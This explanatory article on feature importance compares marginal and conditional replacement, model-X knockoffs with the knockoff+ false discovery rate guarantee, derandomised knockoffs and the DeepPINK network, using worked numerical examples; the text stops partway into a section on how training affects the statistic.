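# Knockoffs and injected noise in feature importance: effects on faithfulness, accuracy and information leakage

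## Estimating importance by replacing inputs with random values

Feature importance methods measure how much each input, or feature, of a predictive model matters, either to the model's output or to the outcome that the model predicts. A feature can be a column of a table, a pixel, a word, or an activation inside a neural network. Many of these methods remove a feature, in practice by replacing its value with another, and record how much the prediction changes or accuracy falls. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) counted 26 published methods of this kind.

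Random values often stand in for a removed feature. In permutation importance, the analyst shuffles a feature's column and measures the loss. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes an R package, traces this method to Leo Breiman's 2001 work. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) introduced model-X knockoffs, which are synthetic copies of the features that preserve the relationships among them and are generated without looking at the outcome. Comparing each feature with its copy lets analysts bound the expected share of false findings. Other methods inject noise while training or fitting an explanation. The noise then affects the optimisation, the faithfulness of the explanation and the accuracy of the predictions, not always in the same direction.

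### Replacing one column

Take an invented table of four flats, with two measurements of floor area that nearly agree.

| Flat | Area, surveyor (m²) | Area, seller (m²) | Distance to centre (km) | Monthly rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 41 | 2 | 700 |
| B | 50 | 49 | 6 | 700 |
| C | 80 | 80 | 4 | 1,400 |
| D | 110 | 111 | 8 | 1,800 |

A trained model predicts the rent as 20 times the surveyor's area minus 50 times the distance. It fits the four rows exactly and ignores the seller's figure. An analyst wants to know how much the surveyor's area contributes to the prediction for flat A.

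Zero replacement sets the flat's area to 0, which lowers the predicted rent from 700 to −100. Mean replacement sets the area to the column's average, 70, which raises the prediction to 1,300. The effect of a zero also depends on how the model was trained. Covert and colleagues point out that a network trained with zeros marking missing data can treat a zero as missing, whereas an ordinary network treats it like any other measurement.

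Marginal replacement draws a value at random from the column, regardless of the rest of the row. For flat A, the four possible draws give predictions of 700, 900, 1,500 and 2,100. Their average is again 1,300 because this model is linear, but the average squared error is 660,000, compared with 360,000 when the mean is the replacement. Over all four flats, the average squared error is 600,000 with random draws and 300,000 with the mean, so using random draws doubles the column's score even though the model and the data stay the same. The squared error from a single draw for flat A can be anywhere from 0 to 1,960,000, so *xplainfi* recommends averaging over repeated draws.

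Conditional replacement draws the new value from its distribution given the features the analyst keeps. Suppose a larger sample of flats shows that the two area figures never differ by more than 1 m². If the seller's figure is 41, the draw must fall between 40 and 42, so the prediction stays between 700 and 740 and the squared error is at most 1,600. The column with the most influence on the model's predictions now appears almost unimportant, because the remaining area figure nearly determines the value the analyst removed.

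Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, write the score of feature $j$ as a difference between two expected losses:

$$\text{importance}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(\tilde{X}_j, X_{-j}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(X))\big]$$

Here $Y$ is the outcome, $f$ the model, $L$ the loss, $X_{-j}$ all the features except $j$, and $\tilde{X}_j$ the replacement for $X_j$. Under marginal replacement, $\tilde{X}_j$ follows the distribution of $X_j$ and is independent of both $X_{-j}$ and $Y$. Under conditional replacement, it follows the distribution of $X_j$ given $X_{-j}$ and is independent of $Y$ given $X_{-j}$. Both replacements remove the information about $Y$ that only $X_j$ carries, but the conditional one keeps information that is also available from the other features.

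Researchers have disagreed about which draw is right. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum defend marginal draws on causal grounds, arguing that when an analyst sets one of a model's inputs by hand, the others stay as they were. Covert and colleagues defend conditional draws as the only way of removing features that is consistent with the axioms of probability. Both also have practical drawbacks. Marginal draws produce rows that never occur, such as a flat listed as 110 m² by the surveyor and 41 m² by the seller, and *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) warns that the scores can then badly mislead. Conditional draws require an estimate of how the features depend on one another, and errors in that estimate carry over to the scores, as *ExplainerPFN* (2026) notes.

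### Importance in the data and importance to the model

Much of this disagreement arises because "importance" can mean either that a feature carries information about the outcome in the data or that a particular model uses the feature.

Take the data first. Two variables are independent if knowing one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged. They are conditionally independent, given some third set of variables, if the same holds for someone who already knows that set. Candès and colleagues define a feature as null if the outcome is independent of it conditionally on all the other features:

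$$P(Y \mid X_j, X_{-j}) = P(Y \mid X_{-j})$$

A null feature can still predict the outcome on its own. If rents depend only on the surveyor's figure and the distance, the seller's figure is null, although it alone would predict the rent about as well as the surveyor's does. Conversely, a feature can be relevant even if it predicts nothing on its own. If the outcome is 1 when two fair coin tosses differ, neither toss alone gives any information about the outcome, but the two together determine it, so both are relevant.

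The definition works awkwardly for exact copies. If the two area columns agreed perfectly, neither would add anything to the other, and both would be null even though area drives the rent. Candès and colleagues give a case with three features in which the third is the first minus the second and the outcome depends on the sum of the first two. Any two of the three determine the remaining one, so all three are null. Adding any amount of independent noise to the third feature, however small, makes the first two relevant and leaves the third null. The definition then gives the answer most people would want, but a finite sample contains very little information for telling near-copies apart.

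Whether a model uses a feature depends only on the function $f$. The model uses the feature if its output ever changes when that input changes and the others stay fixed. Suppose a second model predicts the rent as 20 times the *seller's* area minus 50 times the distance. It is off by 20 on three of the four rents and exact on the other. For practical purposes it predicts as well as the first model, but it ignores the surveyor's column. On the same data, marginal replacement gives that column a score of 600,000 in the first model and zero in the second.

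Janzing and colleagues give a simple example of this. Two binary columns are always equal, each value has probability 1/2, and the model returns the first column. They score features by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages the change from adding a feature over every order in which the features could be added. For a row of ones under conditional replacement, adding the second column alone raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1, because its value determines the first column's. Adding it after the first column changes nothing. The second column therefore scores 1/4, even though the model never uses it. With marginal replacement, it scores zero.

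(This does not contradict the formula above, in which replacing an unused column can never change the loss. The Shapley value also counts the case where the *first* column is missing and the second serves to guess it.)

A feature can also receive a positive importance score when it has nothing to do with the outcome. Ewald and colleagues give an example with two identical standard normal columns, a standard normal outcome independent of both, and a model that returns the first column minus the second. On real rows the model always outputs zero, and its expected squared loss is 1. Replacing the first column with draws from its marginal distribution raises the loss to 3, so the column scores 2. Ordinary training can produce such models. In a simulation with 10,000 rows, the researchers fitted a linear model with interactions to data that included a feature and a slightly noisy copy of it, both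 irrelevant to the outcome. The fitted model contained 0.36 times one minus 0.36 times the other, and permutation importance marked both as relevant.

Conditional replacement of one feature at a time avoids that error. Ewald and colleagues prove that, for any model, a non-zero conditional score implies that the feature is not null. A score of zero doesn't prove that the feature is null, because the model may have missed it or the loss may give the model no reason to use it. For example, a model that minimises squared error can ignore a column that affects only the spread of the outcome, not its average, and still be optimal. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) states that a feature gets a non-zero score on this measure only if the model uses it and it contributes unique information about the outcome. The model does use the surveyor's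 area, but that column contributes almost no unique information.

The choice between marginal and conditional replacement depends on the purpose. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues this with two cases. In the first, a bank refuses a loan and the applicant wants to know what to change. The researchers trained a model on loan records, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set the top features to their means one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with rankings from marginal replacement, because conditional replacement had spread importance onto features that the model did not use. Conditional replacement did better in the second case, where a biologist cares about the genes and uses the model only to find them.

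### Faithfulness, plausibility and two kinds of accuracy

The gene case needs its own measure, recovery accuracy, which is how well an explanation finds the features known to matter. Chen and colleagues took real gene-expression measurements from leukaemia patients, picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They could then count how many of the 40 appeared near the top of each ranking. Measuring recovery accuracy usually requires a simulated outcome, because nobody knows exactly which features matter for a real one. Predictive accuracy, which is how often the model predicts correctly, can be measured with held-out data alone.

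An explanation is faithful to the extent that it shows what the model's output depends on, and plausible to the extent that it matches what people would mark as the reason. This distinction is central to *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights would signal a correct answer, but the highlights would not show how the model reached it. They therefore want tests of faithfulness to exclude human judgement, since people mark what *should* have mattered and a model can be right or wrong for different reasons.

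Faithfulness and recovery accuracy can therefore conflict. A faithful explanation of the second rent model assigns importance to the seller's area. If rents really follow the surveyor's figure, this explanation has poor recovery accuracy, and the model's predictive accuracy does not reveal the problem. The gene experiment used a Lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that tends to keep only a few features from each correlated group. Conditional replacement spread importance back over the group and recovered more of the 40 genes, but the explanation was less faithful because it credited genes that the Lasso had dropped.

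Faithfulness is also the hardest of the four to measure, because nobody has a record of the reasons for a network's predictions to compare explanations with. The usual test erases the features that an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the prediction changes, which again requires choosing what to replace them with. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes all such tests as proxies whose conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be strictly faithful and call for measuring degrees of faithfulness instead.

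Two more quantities apply when a method returns a list of selected features. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of null features among those selected, where an empty list counts as a share of zero. Power is the expected share of the relevant features that the method selects. If a method picks 20 genes in the experiment above and 2 of them are null, the share of false discoveries is 10%, and the method has found 18 of 40 relevant genes, or 45%. Both quantities are averages over repeated data sets, so a method with an FDR of 10% can still return a much worse list on any one data set. A method that never selects anything has an FDR of zero but also zero power.

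Whether a discovery is false depends on the definition of null. Geneticists sometimes accept a variant that is only correlated with an important one, since the two are often close together on the genome. Candès and colleagues object that the discovery is then a region of the genome, while the FDR is still calculated over single variants, so the reported rate can be misleading.

### Where the noise enters

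A mask gives each feature a number that sets how much of that feature the model receives. In a selector and predictor pair, one network chooses features for each input and a second predicts the outcome from only those features. Information leakage occurs when information about the outcome passes through the pattern of the mask or the replacement values instead of through the selected features.

Random values can be introduced in three places, one of which is the data a model is trained on. An analyst using knockoffs adds a synthetic column for every real one, which would take the rent table from three features to six, and trains the model on all of them. The knockoffs must have the swap property, which means that exchanging any features with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution unchanged. A null feature then has no systematic advantage over its knockoff, so a feature that scores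 clearly higher than its knockoff is a candidate for selection.

A method can also add noise to the input that the selector passes to the predictor. *Hide&Seek* (2026) fills the unselected features with random draws from the feature distribution. A fixed value such as zero would show the predictor which features the selector left out. Methods for text do something similar with words.

The remaining use of random values is in fitting a mask to a trained network. The network's weights stay fixed while an optimiser adjusts the mask step by step, and noise replaces whatever the mask removes. Unlike a learner that trains on knockoffs or a predictor that trains on noisy inputs, the network cannot adapt its weights to the random values. If it responds oddly to inputs unlike its training data, that response affects the mask.

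## The knockoff filter and its guarantee

A Lasso fitted to a hundred features gives only some of them non-zero weights. Some of these are selected by chance, and the fit doesn't show how many. Barber and Candès (2014), in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs*, devised knockoffs to estimate that number in linear regression. They fit the regression to the features and knockoffs together, then count the knockoffs that score well. A knockoff carries no information about the outcome that the real features lack, so its score shows how well a null feature can do by chance.

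This first version assumes that the outcome is a weighted sum of the features plus Gaussian noise, so a feature is null exactly when its weight is zero. It also needs more rows than features, and its basic construction needs at least twice as many rows as features. Candès and colleagues (2018) introduced model-X knockoffs, which instead assume that the rows are independent draws from a feature distribution the analyst knows. This method assumes nothing about how the outcome depends on the features. The outcome can be a diagnosis or a survival time, and there can be far more features than rows.

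The requirement to know the feature distribution is easier to meet in some fields than in others. Geneticists who run crossing experiments control the distribution, and many studies have far more records of features than of outcomes. Where the distribution is unknown, analysts estimate it or train a network to generate the knockoffs. The method does not require p-values, whereas the standard procedures for bounding the FDR require a valid one for every feature, which is hard to get outside linear regression. Candès and colleagues simulated 500 rows with 200 features and a coin-toss outcome, and the usual logistic-regression p-value for a feature fell below 5% in about 17% of the runs, rather than 5%.

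### Two requirements and a Gaussian construction

Write $X$ for the features and $\tilde{X}$ for their knockoffs. The first requirement is the swap property. For every set $S$ of features,

$$(X, \tilde{X})_{\text{swap}(S)} \overset{d}{=} (X, \tilde{X})$$

where the left side exchanges each feature in $S$ with its own knockoff and the sign $\overset{d}{=}$ means "has the same distribution as". The second is that the knockoffs are independent of the outcome given the features, $\tilde{X} \perp Y \mid X$. Anyone who generates the knockoffs without looking at the outcome meets the second requirement automatically.

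The swap property fixes every correlation except the one between a feature and its own knockoff, which is left to choose. Two knockoffs must have the same correlation as their originals, and a feature must have the same correlation with another feature's knockoff as with that other feature.

Shuffling the rows of the table, with each row kept whole, doesn't produce knockoffs. The shuffled columns keep their correlations with one another but lose those with the original columns. Barber and Candès simulated 300 rows of 100 features, any two of them correlated at 0.3, and an outcome that depended on 30 of the features. A null feature is slightly correlated with the relevant ones, so the Lasso selects it fairly early, but it selects the shuffled copy very late because the copy isn't correlated with them. At a target FDR of 20%, the shuffled copies gave an actual FDR of 45.61% over 1,000 trials,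 compared with 12.29% for knockoffs.

For Gaussian features with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, it is enough to draw the knockoffs so that features and knockoffs together are Gaussian with covariance

$$G = \begin{bmatrix} \Sigma & \Sigma - \text{diag}(s) \\ \Sigma - \text{diag}(s) & \Sigma \end{bmatrix}$$

If each feature has variance 1, then feature $j$ has correlation $1 - s_j$ with its knockoff. The analyst wants $s_j$ to be large, because a learner can't distinguish a feature from a near-copy. But $G$ must remain a valid covariance matrix, which limits how large $s_j$ can be. The equal-correlation rule sets every $s_j$ to twice the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$, capped at 1.

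Take two features with variance 1 and correlation 0.8. The eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ are 1.8 and 0.2, so $s = 0.4$, and each feature has correlation 0.6 with its knockoff:

| | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $\tilde{X}_1$ | $\tilde{X}_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| $X_2$ | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| $\tilde{X}_1$ | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| $\tilde{X}_2$ | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

Exchanging the labels $X_1$ and $\tilde{X}_1$ leaves every entry of this table where it was. To generate the knockoffs for a row, the usual formulas for a conditional Gaussian distribution give

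$$\tilde{X}_1 = -\tfrac{1}{9}X_1 + \tfrac{8}{9}X_2 + e, \qquad \tilde{X}_2 = \tfrac{8}{9}X_1 - \tfrac{1}{9}X_2 + e$$

where $e$ is a fresh Gaussian draw with variance 16/45, the same draw for both knockoffs. A row with values 1.0 and 0.5 and a draw of 0.3 gets the knockoffs 0.63 and 1.13. It may look odd that the first knockoff consists mostly of the *second* feature, but this is how it comes to be as close to $X_2$ as $X_1$ is without being a copy of $X_1$.

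Equal values of $s$ cannot bring the correlation below 0.6. Unequal values can lower it to 0.28 for the first pair, but the second knockoff is then an exact copy of its original, so the second feature can never beat it. With many features, the smallest eigenvalue tends to be tiny, which makes the equal-correlation rule nearly useless. In a genetic data set with 71,145 features, Candès and colleagues found that the rule gave an average $s$ of 0.08, so the knockoffs had an average correlation of 0.92 with their originals. An approximate optimisation that let $s$ differ between features raised the average $s$ to 0.57. Both constructions have the same bound on the FDR and differ only in power.

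For other distributions, a general recipe draws the knockoffs one at a time, each from the distribution of its feature given all the other features and the knockoffs drawn so far. This satisfies the swap property exactly, but the conditional distributions can be very hard to compute. Candès and colleagues mostly match only the means and covariances, which gives exact knockoffs for Gaussian features and approximate ones otherwise.

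### The statistic W and the coin flips

With the knockoffs in place, the analyst runs a learner on the widened table and obtains an importance score for every feature and every knockoff. The knockoff statistic $W_j$ combines the two scores of pair $j$ into one number that changes sign when the feature and its knockoff trade places. For a Lasso with weights $b_j$ and $\tilde{b}_j$, the obvious choice is

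$$W_j = |b_j| - |\tilde{b}_j|$$

Barber and Candès preferred to start with a penalty so strong that all weights are zero, relax it gradually, and note the penalty at which each column enters the model. Their $W_j$ is the larger of the penalties at which feature $j$ and its knockoff enter, with a plus sign if the feature enters first and a minus sign if the knockoff does.

These numbers are useful because their signs are independent fair coin tosses for null features. To see why, suppose someone secretly swaps one null feature's column with its knockoff's before the analyst runs the learner.

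By the swap property, exchanging feature $j$ with its knockoff doesn't change the joint distribution of features and knockoffs. The knockoffs are independent of the outcome given the features, so the outcome's distribution given a full row of features and knockoffs depends only on the features. Since feature $j$ is null, that distribution depends only on the features other than $j$, which the exchange doesn't change. Therefore, the distribution of the whole table, including the outcome, is the same with and without the exchange.

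The analyst computes the $W$ values from this table, so their joint distribution is also the same with or without the exchange. The exchange turns $W_j$ into $-W_j$ and leaves the other statistics unchanged, so $W_j$ is as likely to be 2.1 as −2.1, whatever the other values are. The same reasoning applies to several null features exchanged one after another. Given the magnitudes of all the $W$ values, every pattern of signs among the null features is therefore equally likely.

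For a relevant feature, the argument fails once the outcome is included. The outcome depends on that feature even when all the others are known, and swapping the feature's column with its knockoff's would break that dependence. The feature's $W$ can therefore tend to be positive, and with a decent learner it does.

### The knockoff+ threshold

Suppose the analyst selects every feature with $W_j \geq t$. The analyst can't directly count the null features among them, but by the coin-flip property, this number has the same distribution as the number of null features with $W_j \leq -t$. The analyst can count all the features with $W_j \leq -t$, which is at least as many as the null ones there. Dividing this count by the number of selected features gives an estimate that tends to overestimate the share of false discoveries.

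The knockoff+ rule adds one to the count and takes the smallest threshold at which the estimate meets the target $q$:

$$T = \min\left\{ t > 0 : \frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \leq -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \geq t\}} \leq q \right\}$$

Only the magnitudes of the $W$ values need checking as candidates for $t$. If none of them qualifies, the rule selects no features. Suppose twelve features have the statistics 5.1, 4.4, 3.9, 3.2, 2.8, 2.5, −1.9, 1.6, 1.2, −0.8, 0.5 and −0.3.

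| Threshold $t$ | Features with $W \leq -t$ | Features with $W \geq t$ | Estimate with the added one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 9 | 4/9 = 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 9 | 3/9 = 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 8 | 3/8 = 0.38 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 8 | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| 1.6 | 1 | 7 | 2/7 = 0.29 |
| 1.9 | 1 | 6 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 6 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| 2.8 | 0 | 5 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| 3.2 | 0 | 4 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 3.9 | 0 | 3 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
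| 4.4 | 0 | 2 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| 5.1 | 0 | 1 | 1/1 = 1.00 |

At a target of 0.2, the first qualifying threshold is 2.5, and the rule selects the top six features. At a target of 0.1, no threshold qualifies, so the rule selects nothing, even though the six largest statistics are all positive.

The numerator of the estimate is never below 1, so a target of $q$ requires at least $1/q$ selections, which is ten for a target of 0.1. If a data set has only eight relevant features, every non-empty list at that target contains at least two null features, so at least a fifth of the list is false. The FDR can then stay at or below 0.1 only if the rule selects no features on at least half of all data sets.

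The FDR guarantee depends on the added one. Without it, the statistics above would yield eight features at a target of 0.2 and six at 0.1. But if every feature is null, the feature with the largest magnitude has a positive sign with probability one half. The estimate at that threshold is then 0/1, so the rule selects at least one feature, and any selection is false. The FDR is therefore at least 50%, whatever the target. For the rule without the added one, Barber and Candès prove a bound only on a modified rate, which adds $1/q$ to the number of selections in the denominator. On a list of several hundred features, the difference hardly matters.

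The proof for knockoff+ is short apart from one step. Let $V^+$ be the number of null features at or above $T$ and $V^-$ the number at or below $-T$. The share of false discoveries is $V^+$ divided by the number of selections, and by the definition of $T$ the number of selections is at least $(1 + V^-)/q$. Hence

$$\text{share of false discoveries} \leq q \cdot \frac{V^+}{1 + V^-}$$

and it remains to show that the fraction on the right averages at most 1. With a threshold near zero and only two null features, the coins give two positives a quarter of the time (fraction 2), one positive half of the time (fraction 1/2), and otherwise none (fraction 0). The average is 3/4. With $n$ null features it is $1 - 2^{-n}$. Without the added one, the fraction would have a zero in its denominator whenever all the coins came up positive.

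The harder step is accounting for the analyst's choice of $T$ after seeing the statistics, which could in principle raise the average fraction. Barber and Candès let the threshold rise from zero, so that features with the smallest statistics in magnitude drop out first. As features drop out, the fraction does not grow on average (it is a supermartingale). The rule stops at the first threshold that meets the target and uses only the counts available at that point. The expected fraction at the stop therefore can't exceed the expected fraction at the start, by a theorem about such stopping rules.

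### What the bound covers

The FDR is an average over repetitions of the whole exercise, so the bound does not apply to any single list of selected features. In the linear version, the average is over the noise in the outcome, with the features and knockoffs held fixed. In the model-X version, it is over the features and knockoffs, and Candès and colleagues show that the bound holds even with the outcomes held fixed.

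The guarantee also bounds the error rate of statements about the data. The learner is used only to find features that are not null. The fitted model has twice as many inputs as needed and usually has no further use after producing the scores. If a bank has a credit model in service and runs knockoffs on the same loan records, the selected features are candidates for what drives default, but the credit model may ignore half of them.

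The bound holds even for a bad learner, because the coin-flip argument doesn't depend on the learner's quality. A bad learner reduces only the power. If it overfits, it gives large weights to null features, but it gives equally large weights to their knockoffs just as often. This produces more large negative values of $W$, which raise the threshold and shorten the list of selected features. If the learner returns random numbers, the sign of every statistic is a coin flip and the rule rarely selects anything.

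This gives the analyst a lot of freedom. Candès and colleagues suggest cross-validating a Lasso and a random forest and taking the scores from whichever has the lower error. They also tested a Bayesian model on simulated data with 300 rows and 1,000 features. With an accurate prior, it had more power than the Lasso and still controlled the FDR, as it would have even if the prior had been wrong.

This freedom holds only if the procedure treats the real columns and the knockoffs alike. An analyst may tune the Lasso by cross-validation on the widened table, but tuning it on the real features first and adding the knockoffs once the weights are partly fitted would break the symmetry. So would a learner that resolves ties in favour of the column listed first. Using the outcome to decide which features to test raises a similar problem. In the genetic study, Candès and colleagues solved it by choosing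 the features with a fifth of the rows and setting each knockoff equal to its original in those rows. The swap property then holds trivially there, and those rows still help the learner to fit its weights.

### From one draw of knockoffs to the next

Knockoffs are random, so an analyst who redraws them from the same data may get a different list. In that same study, Candès and colleagues ran the procedure ten times with fresh knockoffs to look for genetic variants linked to Crohn's disease in 1,917 patients and 2,996 healthy people. The data contained 377,749 variants, many nearly identical to their neighbours, so they grouped the variants into clusters and tested one representative of each, which reduced the number of features to 71,145. At a target of 10%, the ten runs selected 18 clusters on average, compared with 9 in the original analysis of the same data.

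Over the ten runs, 38 clusters appeared at least once. Only 5 appeared in all ten, and 11 appeared in a single run. A later study with about ten times as many people gives some idea of which were real. It confirmed 13 of the 18 clusters that appeared in at least half of the runs, and 5 of the 20 that appeared less often. Another two of the 20 were close to a region it found. Clusters that appeared more often were therefore confirmed more often, but a researcher who ran the procedure once would not have known how often each cluster appeared, and might have reported several that appeared in only one of the ten runs.

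The conditional randomisation test, which Candès and colleagues also propose, avoids relying on a single draw. The analyst draws many conditional replacements for one feature, recomputes its importance each time, and derives a p-value from the rank of the real score among the recomputed ones. In a simulation with 400 rows and 600 features, the test had more power than knockoffs but took roughly three years of computing time, while knockoffs took six hours.

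Repeating the knockoff procedure a few dozen times and combining the lists of selected features takes less computation. Each list has its own FDR guarantee, but that guarantee doesn't cover the union of the lists or the set of features that appear in most of them. *Derandomizing Knockoffs* (Ren, Wei and Candès, 2020) keeps the features selected in at least half of the runs and bounds the expected number of false discoveries rather than the FDR.

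Each of their runs uses a simpler stopping rule. The analyst goes down the features from the largest $|W|$ to the smallest, selects those with a positive $W$, and stops at the $v$-th negative one. With the twelve statistics above, this rule selects six features for $v = 1$ and eight for $v = 2$. A fair coin gives $v$ heads on average before the $v$-th tail, so a run makes at most $v$ false discoveries on average. For the combined list, Ren and colleagues prove a bound of $2v$ without further assumptions. With 31 runs, for instance, the bound improves to $v$ if a null feature is never more likely to be selected in a larger number of runs than in a smaller one. They report that $2v$ was too cautious in every case they had met.

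Ren and Barber (2022), in *Derandomized knockoffs*, recovered the FDR itself by changing what goes into the average. They use e-values, which are non-negative scores whose expected value is at most 1 when a feature is null. A high e-value is evidence against the null, and an average of e-values is again an e-value, no matter how the runs depend on one another. In a run with threshold $T$, a selected feature gets

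$$e_j = \frac{p}{1 + \#\{k : W_k \leq -T\}}$$

where $p$ is the number of features, and an unselected one gets zero. (Strictly, the expected values for the null features add up to at most $p$, which is a weaker condition but suffices.) After averaging over the runs, the analyst looks for the largest $k$ such that $k$ features have an average of at least $p/(\alpha k)$, and selects those features. The FDR is then at most $\alpha$ for any number of runs. With a single run and the same target throughout, the result is the ordinary knockoff+ list.

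This differs from counting votes, as the example with twelve features shows. At a target of 0.2, each of the six selected features has an e-value of 12. Suppose that in ten runs, five of them are selected every time and the sixth eight times, always with no negative statistic beyond the threshold. The five then average 12 and the sixth averages 9.6. A list of six requires each member to average at least 10, so the sixth feature is dropped. A list of five requires an average of at least 12, which the five just reach. Under the rule of half the runs, the sixth feature would have stayed. In their experiments, Ren and Barber found power comparable to that of ordinary knockoffs and far less variation between repeats.

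*One-at-a-time knockoffs* (2025) describes a variant of the linear method that generates each feature's knockoff separately and drops one of the original constraints. This variant also involves a random draw, so it can return a different list of features each time. It too has a derandomised version, which repeats the procedure and keeps the features selected often enough to meet a cut-off.

All these methods either select a feature or don't. In *The stable false discovery rate*, Ramdas (2026) proposes to report a grade between 0 and 1 for each feature instead, and to bound the expected share of the total grade that goes to null features. Selection frequencies, an obvious choice of grade, can break this bound. His example has one relevant feature, two null features and twenty versions of an analysis. All twenty versions select the relevant feature, and one version, a different one on each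 data set, also selects both null features. Each version has an FDR of 1/30. The selection frequencies are 1, 0.05 and 0.05, so null features receive 1/11 of the total, or 9%, on every data set. Their share is higher because the version that errs also has the longest list, and simple counting gives longer lists more weight. If the analyst first divides each version's selections by the length of its list, then averages and rescales so that the top grade is 1, the null features' share falls to 1/30, the same as each version's FDR.

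Ramdas allows the runs to differ in more than the knockoffs, for instance in the test statistic or the patients included, provided that each run keeps its own FDR guarantee and the analyst fixes the set of runs in advance. Redrawing the knockoffs can't show how much a list depends on the sample. With enough draws, a derandomised list becomes a fixed function of the data, but another group of patients may still produce a different list. He shows the size of this effect on leukaemia data from 38 patients, using ordinary p-values instead of knockoffs. Across 120 runs that varied the patients, the test and the treatment of weak measurements, the number of discoveries ranged from 178 to 951. Of the findings with grades above 0.75, 51.3% replicated in a separate group of 34 patients, compared with 5.5% of those with grades of 0.25 or less.

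## Knockoffs fed to a neural network: DeepPINK and its successors

The knockoff filter bounds the FDR for any learner, including a neural network, that treats features and knockoffs alike. In *DeepPINK*, Lu, Fan and colleagues (2018) first fed the features and their knockoffs into a multilayer perceptron (a plain feed-forward network). This network had very little power and in some settings selected no features. They then redesigned the first layer so that each feature competes directly with its own knockoff.

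### One filter for each pair

In DeepPINK, feature $j$ and its knockoff enter the network through a single unit, called a filter, which passes on a weighted sum of the two:

$$F_j = z_j X_j + \tilde{z}_j \tilde{X}_j$$

The two weights start at the same value. The filter outputs go into a perceptron with two hidden layers, trained to minimise squared error plus an L1 penalty, which pushes small weights towards zero. After training, Lu and colleagues multiply together the weights that lead from filter $j$ to the output, which gives one number $v_j$ per pair. The feature's importance is $z_j v_j$, the knockoff's is $\tilde{z}_j v_j$, and the knockoff statistic is the difference of their squares:

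$$W_j = (z_j v_j)^2 - (\tilde{z}_j v_j)^2 = v_j^2\,(z_j^2 - \tilde{z}_j^2)$$

If a pair ends training with filter weights of 0.9 and 0.2 and a $v_j$ of 2, its statistic is 4 × (0.81 − 0.04) = 3.08. A pair with weights of 0.30 and 0.35 and a $v_j$ of 0.5 gets about −0.008. The sign depends only on the two filter weights, which started out equal, and $v_j$ scales the result. In a plain perceptron, a feature and its knockoff have separate, randomly initialized weights into every hidden unit, which makes the comparison noisier.

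The number $v_j$ is a rough measure, because multiplying the weights treats the network as if it were linear. Suppose a network computes the absolute value of a feature with two hidden units, one active for positive values and one for negative values. Their weights from the filter are 1 and −1, and both have a weight of 1 to the output. The products add up to zero, so $W_j$ is zero even though the output depends entirely on that feature. This reduces power but doesn't affect the FDR, since the knockoff's score is also zero.

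Later methods kept the idea but changed what is compared with the knockoffs. *Deep-gKnock* (2019) pairs whole groups of features with their knockoffs, and *DeepROCK* (2023) uses the paired layer to look for interactions between features. *DiffKnock* (Ge and Lu, 2025) combines gradient and filter scores with knockoffs from a trained generator.

### Results from 2018

Lu and colleagues simulated 1,000 rows with between 50 and 3,000 Gaussian features. In the linear design, the outcome was a weighted sum of 30 features plus noise. In the cubic design, it was half the cube of a weighted sum of 10 features, plus noise. They estimated the feature distribution from the data, applied the knockoff+ rule with a target FDR of 0.2, and repeated each setting 20 times. Each cell gives the FDR, then the power.

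| Features | DeepPINK, linear | Plain perceptron, linear | DeepPINK, cubic | Plain perceptron, cubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 / 1.00 | 0.15 / 1.00 | 0.13 / 0.98 | 0.17 / 0.89 |
| 400 | 0.02 / 0.97 | 0.29 / 0.95 | 0.02 / 1.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.40 | 0.07 / 1.00 | 0.04 / 0.16 |
| 3,000 | 0.05 / 0.97 | 0.11 / 0.43 | 0.05 / 1.00 | 0.05 / 0.31 |

Lu and colleagues write that the plain perceptron kept its FDR within the target, but the FDR was 0.29 with 400 features in the linear design. With twenty repetitions and an estimated feature distribution, such a value could occur even if the theory is correct.

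The linear design was also easy. Each feature correlated only with its immediate neighbours, at about −0.4, and the 30 weights were all 1.5 or −1.5. The signal variance was therefore about 110 times the noise variance, a far higher ratio than in most scientific data.

The DeepPINK paper also uses real data to look for HIV-1 mutations that accompany drug resistance. Each feature records whether a virus sample has a given mutation, and the outcome is the logarithm of the sample's resistance to a drug. Virologists have listed the mutations associated with treatment by each class of drugs, and these lists serve as an approximate ground truth. With the same target false discovery rate of 0.2, DeepPINK matched or exceeded the power of the original linear knockoff filter for 9 of 13 drugs, and a similar share of the mutations it selected were not on the lists. For one drug, amprenavir, all 18 mutations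 it selected were on the list.

### How training changes the statistic

The data and the penalty usually determine a Lasso's weights, but a network's weights also depend on the starting values, the order of the rows and when training stops. Knockoffs add one noise input for each feature, and all the inputs compete for weight.

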